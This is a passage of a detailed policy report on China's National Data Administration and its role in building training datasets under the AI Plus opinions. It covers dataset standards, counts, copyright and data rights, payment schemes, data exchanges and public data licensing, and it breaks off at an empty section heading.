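# The National Data Administration and data supply for China's AI Plus action

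## What the AI Plus opinions say about data and who is to act on it

The National Data Administration (NDA) is China's government agency for data policy. It works on data infrastructure, data markets and, increasingly, datasets for training artificial intelligence (AI). AI Plus (人工智能+) is the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy and society. Its main text is a set of opinions that the State Council, China's cabinet, dated 21 August 2025 and published on 26 August as that year's Document No. 11. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated them under the title *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025).

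In the AI Plus opinions, the State Council lists abundant data among China's advantages, along with a complete industrial system and many places to use AI. But before a hospital's records or a steel mill's sensor logs can become training data, someone has to collect, clean and describe them, and whoever holds them needs a reason to let others use them. The State Council addresses this problem in one short item out of fourteen, which does not mention the NDA.

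### The NDA and its parent ministry

The NDA belongs to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry. The NDRC has an unusually wide remit. According to CSIS, a think tank in Washington, this remit includes foreign debt, investment, regional development and the Belt and Road Initiative.

The plan for a data agency came before the national legislature in March 2023, as part of a reorganisation of the State Council. The government's website, gov.cn, reported that the new bureau would build up the basic institutions for data, coordinate the sharing and use of data resources, and advance planning for the digital economy and a "Digital China". It would take over some functions from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and others from the NDRC. The reorganisation also covered finance, science and technology. Xu (2023) noted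 in *What does China’s newly launched National Data Bureau mean to China* that many observers saw it as the Communist Party tightening its hold on sectors that matter for growth and political stability.

The agency opened on 25 October 2023. According to Lingua Sinica's *National Data Administration of China*, it has five internal departments and vice-ministerial rank. That rank is half a step below the ministries whose data it is supposed to coordinate. Liu Liehong became its director in July 2023. Xinhua's *China's data industry more than doubles in market size during 2021-2025 period* (2025) reports that he also sits on the NDRC's Party leadership group, so the two bodies are linked through him as well as administratively. Liu was still director in late November 2026, when Yicai's *国家数据局局长刘烈宏赴黑龙江省调研数字中国建设工作* (2026) reported on his tour of universities, companies and a computing centre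 in Harbin.

### Direction to officials, not a statute

"Opinions" (意见) are a standard form of Chinese administrative document. A higher body uses them to set goals for lower bodies, and leaves much of the method to those bodies. The State Council addressed the AI Plus opinions to the provincial governments and to its own ministries, commissions and agencies, not to companies, courts or citizens. The text contains no penalties and gives nobody a right to sue. It binds officials through the administrative hierarchy, and its closing part lets regions and departments adapt their measures to local conditions.

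The opinions leave lawmaking for later. Item 13 calls for better AI laws, regulations and ethical codes and for progress on legislation, but it names no bill or date. Item 8 covers property rights and copyright without changing any rules, so the opinions' publication did not alter the legal position of a developer training a model on copyrighted books.

Lower levels of government pass on the State Council's direction in documents of their own. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市人民政府办公厅关于印发《重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案》的通知* (2025), issued in December, cites the State Council's document as its basis and sets a faster timetable for AI adoption in the city than the national one.

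### Item 8, clause by clause

The first six items of the AI Plus opinions cover action in science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. The other eight cover supporting capabilities, namely models, data supply, computing power, conditions for applications, open source, talent, policy and law, and security. The opinions set numerical targets only for the adoption rate of smart devices and AI agents (over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030), not for data.

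Data supply is item 8. It consists of a heading and four sentences.

The first sentence calls for continued work on high-quality datasets for AI, led by applications. "High-quality dataset" is an official term for data that has been collected and processed so that it can be used directly to train a model and improve it. "Led by applications" means starting from a use, such as spotting faults on a production line, and then assembling the data it needs, rather than gathering whatever data is at hand and hoping that someone finds a use for it. An NDRC official gave a reason for this emphasis when the document came out. Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025) reports that the official listed mismatches between supply and demand, and "last-mile" obstacles to real use, among the problems AI faced in China.

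In the second sentence, the State Council calls for property and copyright rules suited to AI. Property rules settle who may hold, use or profit from data, while copyright protects the works inside it, such as books, articles and pictures. The State Council does not specify whom the new rules should favour. They could give developers more freedom to train on other people's works, or set clearer terms on which developers pay for them. The State Council also directs officials to secure the release of copyrighted content from publicly funded projects. The text gives no examples, but research reports, textbooks and digitised archives would all seem to fit. The release has to be lawful and compliant, so an author or publisher who holds rights in such a work does not lose them through item 8.

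Third, the State Council suggests compensating data suppliers for their costs and giving them a share of revenue, in proportion to the value their data contributes. A company that has spent years building up maintenance records has little reason to hand them over for nothing. But a trained model mixes data from many sources, and item 8 includes no method for working out how much each one added.

In the last sentence, the State Council says it wants data labelling and synthetic data technologies to develop, along with a larger industry of firms that process data and sell data services. Data labelling adds descriptions, answers or judgements to raw data so that a model can learn from it. Synthetic data comes from models or simulators instead of the world, and is useful where real examples are rare or expensive. Pu Songtao, of the China Center for Information Industry Development, told Economic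 Information Daily that labelling, cleaning and data storage businesses stood to gain from AI Plus.

On datasets and labelling, item 8 gave the State Council's backing to work that the NDA had already begun. The NDRC, the NDA and two other ministries had issued a policy on labelling dated December 2024, the NDRC's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of the Data Labeling Industry* (2025). In June 2025, two months before the AI Plus opinions, Liu told robotics companies that "wherever 'AI+' goes, high-quality datasets will be built there", as SMM's *Liu Liehong* (2025) translates it.

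### How firm the wording is

Chinese policy documents show how much weight a task carries mainly through their verbs. Readers can check item 8's verbs in the original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025).

| Task in item 8 | Verb | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Build high-quality datasets | 持续加强, keep strengthening | Instruction |
| Suit property and copyright rules to AI | 完善, improve | Instruction, with the content left open |
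| Release copyrighted content from publicly funded projects | 推动, push for | Instruction to promote, within the law |
| Compensate costs and share revenue | 鼓励探索, encourage exploring | Invitation |
| Develop labelling and synthetic data | 支持发展, support the development of | Promise of support, by unstated means |
| Expand data processing and services | 培育壮大, cultivate and grow | General aim of industrial policy |

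The payment clause is the weakest, because officials need only encourage others to explore forms of payment. English readers can easily miss this. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, a commentary with its own full translation, uses the phrase "pilot mechanisms" for payment, which sounds like an organised programme. It also says officials should "ensure" the release of publicly funded content, but the Chinese verb only means "push for", so CSET's "promote" is closer.

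Even the firm clauses are easy to satisfy. Item 8 contains no number, deadline or budget, so a ministry that built one good dataset could say it had complied. Item 13 promises more fiscal and financial support for AI in general, but gives no amount and sets nothing aside for data. Item 10 is a little more concrete, since it calls for a batch of national pilot bases for AI applications, but it doesn't specify how many.

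Numerical targets came later, from lower-level government bodies. In January 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other bodies published the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (2026), which sets a target of 100 high-quality industrial datasets by 2027.

### Data in the other items

Item 1, on science, calls for open, shared, high-quality scientific datasets, partly so that models can handle research data that mixes several forms. Item 11, on open source, calls for bringing together and opening up models, tools and datasets. Item 14 lists data resources, algorithms, infrastructure and applications among the things that need stronger security. Data also comes up briefly in item 9, which calls for coordinating it with computing power, electricity and networks, and in item 6, which calls for more international cooperation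 on data.

These requests conflict. A dataset that anyone can download earns its supplier no revenue share, and one that holds sensitive industrial records may be unsafe to open at all. The State Council did not specify which data should be free, which should be paid for and which should stay closed, so whoever carries out the document has to decide.

### Who has to act

The AI Plus opinions assign coordination to the NDRC and do not name the NDA. This omission is only weak evidence about the NDA's role, because the NDRC is the only government body that the State Council singles out for a task. The opinions also do not name MIIT or the Ministry of Education, both of which later led AI Plus plans of their own.

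Three days after the opinions were published, NDRC officials explained the programme to the press and promised to prevent "disorderly competition" and copycat projects, as Zhu reported in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap*. The NDRC was still planning supporting documents in May 2026, according to *NDRC*, Xu's (2026) report for People's Daily Online.

State Council documents sometimes include an annex that assigns each task to a lead ministry. The AI Plus opinions have no such annex, and no separate public document appears to name the NDA as the lead for item 8. The ministries may well have an internal list, but without a public one, the case for treating item 8 as the NDA's job has to rest on other evidence.

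Coordinating the sharing and use of data resources was part of the NDA's general mandate from the start, and most of item 8 falls under it. Item 8 also covers copyright, which was not among the duties that gov.cn listed for the agency in 2023, so another body would presumably have to lead on that. Because the NDRC manages the NDA, when the State Council tells the NDRC to coordinate AI Plus, the NDRC can pass the data work to the NDA without further authority from above.

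The NDA's next steps are the strongest evidence. Within days of publication, at a big-data expo in Guiyang, Liu promised faster construction of high-quality datasets, as Fan and Yang (2025) reported in *China looking to leverage big data as force for transformation*. In April 2026 the agency published a draft plan for industry datasets, the *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), which it presented as a way to carry out AI Plus. Under the draft, the NDA "shall play the overall coordination role" on datasets, together with the relevant departments. The NDA issued the final version, the Dataset Plan, on 3 June, as the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, noted. This is the nearest thing to a public assignment of responsibility. But the NDA wrote it for itself, presumably with the NDRC's consent, so it carries less weight with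 other ministries than a line from the State Council would have.

Those ministries matter because they oversee the hospitals, schools and factories that hold much of the data. The NDA, as a vice-ministerial bureau, is poorly placed to give the ministries orders, so it works by co-signing documents with them. It had issued its earlier plan for data use, Data Elements ×, with 16 other bodies. In 2025 it joined with 26 ministries to pick 72 lead organisations and assign 140 dataset-building tasks, as Gao (2025) reported in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*. The NDA tends to be listed last among the issuers of plans for single sectors, as in MIIT's plan for manufacturing and the Ministry of Education's plan for schools and universities, *教育部等五部门关于印发《“人工智能+教育”行动计划》的通知* (2026).

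The roles of MIIT and the NDA clearly overlap on factory data. In April 2026 they jointly launched a campaign to develop models and datasets together in 20 industries, including steel, petrochemicals and non-ferrous metals, according to Securities Times' *两部门发文实施2026年“模数共振”行动* (2026). The MIIT-led plan sets the target of 100 industrial datasets, while the NDA claims coordination of datasets overall. If the 100 datasets are not ready by 2027, an outsider would struggle to tell which agency had fallen short.

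In October 2026, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang attended the inauguration of China National Data Group in Xiongan, the new city south of Beijing. The group is a state-owned enterprise directly under the central government, and its business is developing and using data resources. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier attends inauguration of state-owned enterprise focused on data* (2026) reports that Ding linked its founding to opportunities in AI and told government departments to support it and related companies to cooperate with it. The article does not specify how the group will divide the work with the NDA.

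## How industry datasets are built, tested and counted

The NDA, MIIT and the other bodies that share the work on datasets have a common definition. TC609, a national committee on data standards, issued it in August 2025 with a set of technical documents. The Jamestown Foundation noted that the definition requires data to be processed, ready for training and able to improve a model's performance.

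That condition is demanding because someone has to train a model to find out whether a dataset improves it, whereas anyone can check whether a file is tidy by opening it. Taken literally, it means that a dataset nobody has trained on is not yet known to be a high-quality dataset.

TC609 sorts the datasets into classes by the kind of knowledge they hold:

| Class | Background needed to understand it | Typical sources | Sensitivity |
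|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (通识) | None | Encyclopedias, internet platforms | Low |
| Industry general knowledge (行业通识) | Professional training | Academic papers, industry reports, official documents | Low |
| Industry professional knowledge (行业专识) | Deep training and operating experience | Organisations' internal business and management systems | High |

The Dataset Plan applies to the two industry classes. An outsider can easily collect published papers on welding, but the records of which welds failed on a particular production line, and why, are in the manufacturer's own systems. A model for that factory probably needs those records most, since developers can already get much of the public material.

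### The Dataset Plan

The NDA took comments on its draft from 15 to 22 April 2026. It dated the final text 3 June, published it on 8 June and addressed it to the provinces' data authorities. A day after publication, Jiang (2026) called it a draft plan in the South China Morning Post article *The world faces an AI data crunch*, although the NDA had already issued it for implementation.

The plan has six "special actions", through which the NDA wants to expand the supply of datasets, upgrade labelling, raise quality, put datasets to use in industry, manage them from collection to audit, and get people to trade and pay for them.

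The goals for the end of 2028 contain no numbers, so the NDA could declare success on almost any result. In the Chinese text, printed by Yicai (2026), the NDA says it wants "a batch" (一批) of datasets that cover key fields and have proved useful in practice. It also wants batches of showcase applications, innovative data companies, specialists, tools and standards.

The final text differs from the National Data Administration's April draft in several places:

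| Point | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | 18 key fields and 5 innovative ones | 19 key fields and the same 5 innovative ones |
| Effect required by the definition | Better models, AI agents and smart devices | Better model performance |
| Experts who label data | Certification and registration | Certification only |
| New zones for data labelling | Warning against following trends and low-level duplication | No such warning |
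| Technical standards | Validation and use | Also references to them in industrial policy, government procurement and tenders |

The key fields include scientific research, manufacturing, healthcare, weather services, public security and housing. The innovative fields are the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft), embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world), intelligent driving, the "smart ocean" and biomanufacturing.

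The NDA added one field, social credit, which covers the government's records of whether companies and people meet their legal and financial obligations. The Jamestown Foundation expects the datasets to make the social credit system and policing more effective. The plan only lists the field and does not describe what models trained on such data would do. Work on it had started earlier. One of the first 104 exemplary datasets that the NDA named in August 2025 held public credit files, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Four Projects from Jiangsu Make the List of National Exemplary High-quality Dataset* (2025).

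Dropping the warning about duplication may only be a change in tone, since the NDA still asks regions to set up labelling zones in an orderly way that suits local conditions. But the NDRC had promised to prevent copycat AI projects, and the draft addressed the same risk in labelling more directly.

### Building a dataset for a robot's hand

The basic method comes from guidelines that the NDA released in Guiyang on 28 August 2025. Six research bodies wrote them under the NDA's guidance. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards organisations, lists the steps as data requirement, planning, collection, preprocessing, labelling and model validation.

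In the Dataset Plan, the NDA asks for an inventory of the data each industry has and another of the datasets it wants. Beijing has published several lists of wanted datasets. One, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), came out in March with 80 entries.

Entry 5 is a request for data on dexterous manipulation, meaning fine work with a robotic hand, for use in factories, homes and laboratories. The supplier must provide the joint positions of the hand and arm, colour video, touch readings and point clouds (sets of measured points that describe a three-dimensional shape). Every type of data must have a rate of at least 30 frames a second, and the sensors' timestamps may differ by no more than 16 milliseconds.

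At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. An error of 16 milliseconds is just under half a frame, so software can match each touch reading to the right frame, and a model can learn which pressure goes with which finger position. With a much larger error, the recording could show pressure before the fingers had reached the cup.

The entry omits the buyer's name, the hours of recordings the buyer wants and the price it would pay. A supplier would have to find out all three before starting.

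Several other entries call for recordings of robots that people steer by remote control. These are slow to collect, because each hour of data takes at least an hour of an operator's time. The Dataset Plan supports simulation and synthetic data to supplement real recordings. Liu told an expo in May 2026 that high-quality datasets were a key foundation for a robot's loop of perception, decision and action, as Xinhua's *National Data Administration* (2026) reported.

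Buyers don't agree on how far simulated data can replace real recordings. The bureau's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单*, a June list of 65 requested datasets, includes a robotics entry for simulated data alongside real recordings. Another entry requires data from real places and real tasks, and suppliers are to avoid anything scripted or laboratory-like.

Preprocessing comes next, which for the robot hand would mean throwing out broken recordings, lining up the timestamps and converting the files to one format. Some buyers also want suppliers to blur faces and private areas.

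Then comes labelling, for which the Dataset Plan describes three arrangements:

- A model labels the data and a person corrects it.
- A person labels the data and a model checks it.
- A model labels the data and a model checks it, with no person in between.

For the robot hand, a model could mark where each grasp starts and ends, and a person could fix the mistakes. Entry 5 sets no standard for this. Entry 6, which covers video of remotely operated arms, requires labels for objects' positions, actions and context, with consistency above 95%. An entry on robot perception in the June list calls for initial labelling, a review and a spot check, with at least 98.5% of labels correct.

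The NDA wants specialists to label the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because some labelling requires expert knowledge, such as a welder's ability to recognise a bad weld. In these later stages of training, a model learns from worked examples or from scored attempts. The certification of experts is meant to support this specialist labelling. The plan also encourages colleges to teach labelling and graduates to take it up, including as flexible work.

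Seven pilot cities lead the labelling industry: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. By the end of June 2026 they had labelled over 119 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and employed 140,000 people, according to 吴 and 刘 (2026) in *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个*. Gao reported that the volume was over 85 petabytes at the end of 2025, and that the work had been used in developing 260 models. The volume grew by about 40% in those six months.

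Beijing's lists also show how loosely some people use the term "high-quality dataset". Five cybersecurity entries in the June list are marked "no processing needed", although the official definition includes processing. An entry on tongue images for traditional Chinese medicine ends with the question "will this do?" (这样能行么). The bureau seems to have passed on the requests with little editing.

### Testing the data on a model

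The NDA calls its evaluation method "data quality validation + model application feedback", which seems to correspond to the static and dynamic evaluation in TC609's documents.

In the static part, evaluators examine the data for accuracy, completeness, timeliness and consistency. For the robot hand, they would check for missing frames, unsynchronized clocks and wrong labels. In the dynamic part, they look at how a model performs with the data. A fair test would train only one of two copies of the same model on the new dataset, then see whether that copy drops fewer cups than the other on tasks neither had seen. The Dataset Plan calls for test datasets covering many industries to support such comparisons, but it sets no pass mark.

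Some buyers already require datasets to be tested on a particular model. One entry in Beijing's June list is for hard university-level science questions that a designated model answers correctly no more than 45% of the time. The same questions could fail this test a few months later if the buyer switched to a stronger model.

That is a problem for another of the NDA's aims, "one evaluation, nationwide mutual recognition". The static results should carry over from one province to another, because a missing frame is missing whoever uses the dataset. Results from tests on a model may not, because a set of factory images might help a small model a great deal but add nothing to a larger one already trained on similar images. A nationally valid certificate would be much more useful if it recorded which model the evaluators used and for what task.

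Datasets must also meet a content rule. TC609's quality documents list a "correct" viewpoint as one of five marks of quality, and the compliance indicators bar illegal content from training data. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the committee's definition of illegal content includes discriminatory content, commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights and anything that violates "socialist core values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues.

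The rule on values hardly matters for recordings of a robotic hand, but it could matter a lot for news archives, history textbooks or conversations, because an accurate and complete dataset could still fail for political reasons. A high score under the Chinese standards is therefore partly a political judgement as well as a technical one.

### The national platform

Suppliers can publish finished datasets on the National Dataset Management Service Platform, which opened on a trial basis on 29 April 2026. They can also have datasets evaluated there. Users can search for datasets, and officials can manage the catalogue and monitor dataset construction. The National Data Development Research Institute, which also helped to write the 2025 guidelines, built the platform and runs it under the NDA's guidance.

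The NDA describes the system as "physically distributed, logically centralised". The Jamestown Foundation sees the platform as a way to aggregate data from across government agencies for AI training. The Dataset Plan calls more narrowly for connecting information such as catalogues, supply and demand, which would leave the data with whoever holds it. A listing shows that a supplier says it has a dataset, but a user may still have to negotiate for access.

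### What the totals measure

The NDA has announced totals for the whole country several times:

| Date | Datasets | Volume (petabytes) | Average size (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Over 35,000 | Over 400 | About 11 |
| December 2025 | Over 100,000 | Over 890 | About 9 |
| June 2026 | About 120,000 | Over 1,565 | About 13 |
| August 2026 | Over 126,000 | Over 1,815 | About 14 |

Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) gives the June 2026 figures. The August figures, apparently the latest, came from an NDA official at the Guiyang expo and were reported in IT之家's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超 12.6 万个，总体量超 1815PB* (2026). GDN Online (2026) carries the same numbers from Xinhua, but the two reports don't confirm each other because both rely on the NDA.

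From June 2025 to June 2026, the number of datasets rose 3.4-fold and their volume 3.9-fold. The growth was strangely uneven. About 65,000 of the new datasets appeared in the second half of 2025, or some 350 a day, but most of the new volume came in the first half of 2026. The growth rates that the NDA announced imply a total of about 960 petabytes at the end of March 2026, only about 70 more than in December. The total then grew by around 600 petabytes in three months.

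Some of this may be data that organisations already held but only reported then, perhaps because the national platform had just opened. A few very large collections of video or scientific measurements could also explain it. The announcements don't include a breakdown that would show whether either explanation is right.

A dataset's volume is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it. The average dataset of 13 terabytes could hold over four trillion Chinese characters of plain text, or less than 20 hours of uncompressed full-HD video from a single camera. Volume also doesn't show how much work went into the data. Even if the national total included everything the seven labelling cities had labelled by June 2026, their data would make up less than 8% of the total.

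The number of datasets depends on what counts as one, which the announcements do not explain. The NDA's rules for its yearly survey of data resources, *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), give an idea of how it collects such figures. The survey may not be the source of the announced totals, because those come out more than once a year. Organisations fill in their own numbers online. Officials then check that the parts do not exceed the whole, and ask about large changes from earlier figures. The rules don't require anyone to open a dataset. They define a dataset as "a collection made up of data", so a hospital with ten years of scans could report one dataset or ten.

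Duplication could also inflate the totals if two companies held the same data and both reported it. Individual buyers sometimes limit repetition within a dataset. For example, the ship-inspection entry in Beijing's June list requires at least 99% of the content to have a similarity score below 0.85. The NDA has not announced a comparable check for the national figures.

The totals also don't show how much of the data is used. In the yearly survey, the NDA asks companies how many terabytes they used to train AI and what share of their stored data nobody had opened for a year. If it published those two figures for the high-quality datasets, they would be more informative than another total in petabytes.

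The national platform published just over 1,700 datasets between April and August 2026, according to 金融界's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个，总体量超1815PB* (2026). The site labels the article as AI-generated from third-party data, so the number may be unreliable. If it is right, outsiders could find little more than 1% of the country's high-quality datasets on the platform. The others may still exist, since the platform was new and owners of confidential records may never list them. But a company looking for training data can't treat the national total as a measure of what is available.

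No outside audit of the datasets' quality appears to exist. The 104 exemplary cases are the closest thing to public evidence, because they have named owners and purposes. One is a dataset for inspection and safety control at the power company China Huadian, as the Jiangsu Provincial Government noted. But the NDA chose the cases itself, and they made up about 0.3% of the datasets it had counted by then.

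Dataset counts are on a different scale in Guizhou, the province that hosts the Guiyang expo. Its plan for 2026 to 2028 sets targets of over 30 provincial datasets in key industries by the end of 2026, 60 by 2027 and 100 by 2028, according to 贵州广播电视台's *七大行动推进行业高质量数据集建设，贵州明确41项重点任务* (2026). The province also wants over 40,000 people working in data labelling by 2028. It picked 25 local specialities, including new materials, mineral processing and the liquor baijiu, and wants one dataset and one set of standards for each niche or supply chain.

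If all 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland reached Guizhou's 2028 target of 100 datasets, they would have 3,100 in total, or about 2.5% of the national total for August 2026. Guizhou must therefore be using larger units or stricter criteria than the NDA when it counts datasets. MIIT's target of 100 industrial datasets by 2027 is similarly small. Targets of this size are much easier to check, since a province or ministry can publish a list of 100 datasets with their owners and uses.

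## Who may use the data, and who pays for it

A model developer may never get to use a dataset, even one the NDA has counted, because the holder can refuse to share it. In *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, Lin Tao (2025) traced this problem in China to companies' incentives, unclear laws and the way government bodies hold their data.

### Why holders keep data back

Anyone who buys data can copy it almost for free, so a company that sells its records once may struggle to sell them again. The records also tend to suit only one purpose. Lin cites an investment firm's report that some Chinese self-driving companies could use only about 2% of their old road-test data when they moved to end-to-end models, in which one network handles the whole task from sensor readings to driving. A company therefore has little reason to prepare its data for buyers whose needs may soon change.

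Copyright adds a legal risk. Under China's 2023 rules for generative AI, developers must use data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. The Copyright Law lists 13 situations of fair use, in which someone may use a work without permission or payment, but none of them clearly covers training a model. Lin gives the example of CNKI, a large database of academic papers, which accused the AI search company Metaso of infringement. Metaso replied that it had used only bibliographic entries and abstracts, which it considered fair use. It then stopped including CNKI's material, which ended the dispute without settling the legal question.

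The privacy rules are also hard to follow. Many parties handle training data, so a developer can't easily confirm that everyone whose data it includes gave consent. The standard for anonymising data is strict and vague, and small companies can't afford to check by hand what their software has missed. Blurring faces makes images less useful for training cars and robots.

Government bodies hold medical records, exam questions and court documents that would be valuable for training, but each locality develops and prices its own data. Lin compares this to a motorway with several independently run toll booths. A developer who wanted records from ten cities might need ten approvals.

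Lin's main remedy is to be "loose on the way in, strict on the way out" (宽进严出), relaxing the rules on what goes into a model and concentrating on what the model does. Lin would add an exception for text and data mining to the Copyright Law, as in the EU. Developers could leave some personal information in training data, as long as they managed the data safely and the model's outputs met security requirements. Lin also wants a national platform for public data, where a single approval could cover several companies and localities would earn revenue according to what they contributed.

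The paper relies on cases and legal analysis, so it can't show which obstacle blocks the most data. Lin says companies will trade data even in legal grey areas when the technology and the profits are clear, which is a reason to doubt that the law is the main obstacle. The main remedy also has a drawback for patients and authors, because a developer can't easily remove their data from a model that has been trained on it.

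### The three data rights in a hospital's scans

Chinese data policy mostly avoids the question of who owns data. Instead, it divides control into the rights to hold, use and operate data. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained in Securities Times' *国家数据局出手 六大行动给AI装上“优质数据引擎”* that holding means keeping data under one's own control, using means processing it internally, and operating means supplying it to others.

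Suppose a hospital hires a labelling firm to outline the tumours in its chest scans, and a developer wants to train a diagnostic model on the labelled scans.

| Party | What it could do | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Store the scans, use them in its own work and license them to others | Whether patients who agreed to treatment also agreed to training |
| Labelling firm | Process the scans as its contract allows | Whether it has any rights in the outlines it drew, or may use them to improve its own software |
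| Developer | Train a model, if it has acquired the right to use the scans | Whether the hospital has any claim on the model, or on later versions of it |

The developer couldn't resell the labelled scans without the right to operate them, even if it had a complete copy. Dividing the rights lets the hospital sell one kind of access without giving up the rest. But the three rights only govern relations between organisations. The patients still have their own rights under privacy law, and the hospital can't license those away.

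In the Dataset Plan, the NDA tells officials to implement the three rights but doesn't explain who gets which right when several parties have worked on the same data. On 26 November 2026, it opened a consultation on twelve measures on the subject. Xinhua reports that these would apply the property rules to AI training and inference (running a trained model), address relations between data handlers and their contractors, and develop ways to decide who is liable when data changes hands. Yicai's summary lists separate measures for data that an organisation collects or generates, derived data, and data obtained by agreement. In the example, these three kinds of data seem to be the scans, the labelled version and the developer's copy.

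### What happened to fair use

The November measures are only a draft, and the Dataset Plan changed a good deal between its own draft and final text. The National Data Administration proposed in April to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright". That sentence does not appear in the Chinese text of the final plan. The changes are all in item 15:

| Point | April draft | Final text |
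|---|---|---|
| Three data rights | Clarify the allocation of property rights in datasets, following the three-way division | Implement the three-way division |
| Fair use | "Appropriately expand" it while protecting lawful rights | No mention |
| Training | Explore a flexible regulatory system | Improve the rules on using data |
| Copyrighted works | No mention apart from fair use | Promote their "orderly" (有序) use in training |
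| Permission and revenue | No mention | Improve how holders authorise use and how the parties share revenue |
| Synthetic data | No mention | Study the new problems it raises |
| General aim | Balance property protection with innovation | The same |

The NDA dropped fair use and flexible regulation from the final text of its sectoral AI datasets plan. It still wants developers to train on copyrighted works, and the final text is more direct about this than the draft. Trivium China's *NDA’s sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) suggested that the authorities were struggling with intellectual property in AI, and its headline is right about fair use and flexible regulation.

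The NDA changed its methods more than its aim. Authorisation and revenue sharing suggest a licensing system rather than free use. The June terms are therefore better for authors and publishers than the April ones, although the word "orderly" is vague enough to allow an exception later.

The NDA may have backed off because it lacked the authority. Only the national legislature can amend the Copyright Law, and copyright was not among the agency's original duties. Neither text changed the law.

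### Ways of paying

The State Council only encouraged officials to explore payment for data in the AI Plus opinions. In the Dataset Plan, the NDA lists many forms that payment could take, but most of them are still suggestions:

| Way of paying | How it works | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sale through a data exchange | A supplier lists a dataset and a buyer pays for it | In operation |
| Subscription or API | A buyer pays for continuing access, often through software that requests data automatically | In commercial use for business data; encouraged for industry datasets |
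| Purchase budgets | Agencies and state firms set money aside for data | Encouraged |
| Exchange for a model | A supplier gives data and gets a model or service | Encouraged |
| Price per token | A buyer pays by the number of tokens, the small units into which a model divides text or other data | To be explored |
| Loan collateral | A company pledges a dataset to a lender | Encouraged, alongside trials of registering and valuing datasets |

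Chinese companies sell data, and the value of trade in their data products and services rose by 39.8% in 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *In 2025, the transaction volume of data products and services* (2026). But that figure covers more than training data, and without a total in yuan it doesn't show how large the market is.

The NDA wants government departments, state-owned enterprises and AI companies to budget for data purchases and buy first, so that others get used to paying. The request doesn't specify an amount, and neither does an earlier central policy that lets regions and departments set aside money for data products. Some cities offer money, but for building datasets rather than buying data. In August 2025 Xiamen's city government offered to cover up to 30% of the approved investment in a good dataset, with a limit of 5 million yuan. The city chooses projects by the data's size,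 quality and results in use.

Exchanging data for a model instead of cash spares both sides from working out what the data is worth in yuan. The hospital could provide its scans in return for free use of the finished diagnostic tool. It would avoid the unsolved problem of calculating its share of the model's revenue, but it couldn't easily tell whether the deal was fair. *China to boost AI-focused data trading* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the NDA and three other bodies backed such arrangements in February 2026. Their guidelines also cover trading data for services, orders or chances to use it in a real setting, and contributing data to a company as capital.

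Token pricing would give buyers and sellers a common unit, but a token count measures length, not usefulness. A hospital would earn more by pasting the same standard paragraph into every report. Different models also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so buyers and sellers would first have to agree on which model's count to use.

Lenders also have reason to worry about whether they could sell the collateral if a borrower defaults. A dataset made for one company may not interest anyone else, and it could lose most of its value when the technology changes, as the self-driving companies' road-test data did. A leak would be worse still, because buyers might then get the data for free.

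### Data exchanges

Data exchanges are state-supervised marketplaces. The first opened in Guiyang in 2014, and many cities and provinces followed. The exchanges check participants, match buyers with sellers and can handle delivery and settlement, which should make strangers more willing to trade.

The checks can also drive companies away. According to Lin, one exchange refuses to list data that hasn't passed a compliance review or to allow a trade without a specific use. Some exchanges have required companies to store their data with the exchange in advance, which made the companies nervous.

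Central policy since 2022 has also called for separating exchanges from data dealers, so that the organisation running the market doesn't compete with its users. *我国数据流通服务体系研究* (2026) argues that existing exchanges should keep both roles until the market matures. That may be practical while there is little trade, but the exchanges would benefit from the delay, and two of the paper's three authors are from the Shanghai and Jiangsu data exchanges. Hou and Shi, legal scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, warn in *数据交易所的双重属性及规则建构* (2026) that exchanges could also extend their powers to deals made elsewhere. They propose treating exchanges as gatekeepers, with duties to promote fair competition and limits on what they may do outside their own markets.

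### Public data under licence

Different rules apply if the hospital in the example is public. The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council have issued opinions on public data, which they define as data that government bodies, enterprises and public institutions produce while carrying out legal duties or providing public services. A public hospital's scans seem to fit this definition.

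Under the opinions, government bodies can share data with each other, publish it for anyone to use, or license it to an operator. The operator turns the data into products and sells them, so a developer would buy from the operator and might never deal with the hospital that the data came from. A licence can cover all of an authority's data, one field or one use. The authority has to disclose who holds the licence, what it covers and how long it lasts. The operator must publish a list of its products and may not abuse a dominant position.

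Products for public administration or public benefit can be free under certain conditions. Operators charge for commercial products that serve industry where a fee is necessary, under government price guidance. A tool that detects tumours could fall into either group, since it would help patients and make money for its developer.

Operators generally can't sell raw records, because the opinions call for strict control over unpublished raw public data entering the market directly. This protects patients but also limits what developers get. A developer who needs tumour images, for example, would have little use for statistics on tumour sizes.

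The central government left much of the licensing to the regions, so the opinions don't remove the access fees that Lin describes. They also contain a warning about "corruption in data", a real danger when officials choose who may profit from a public resource.

### Trusted data spaces

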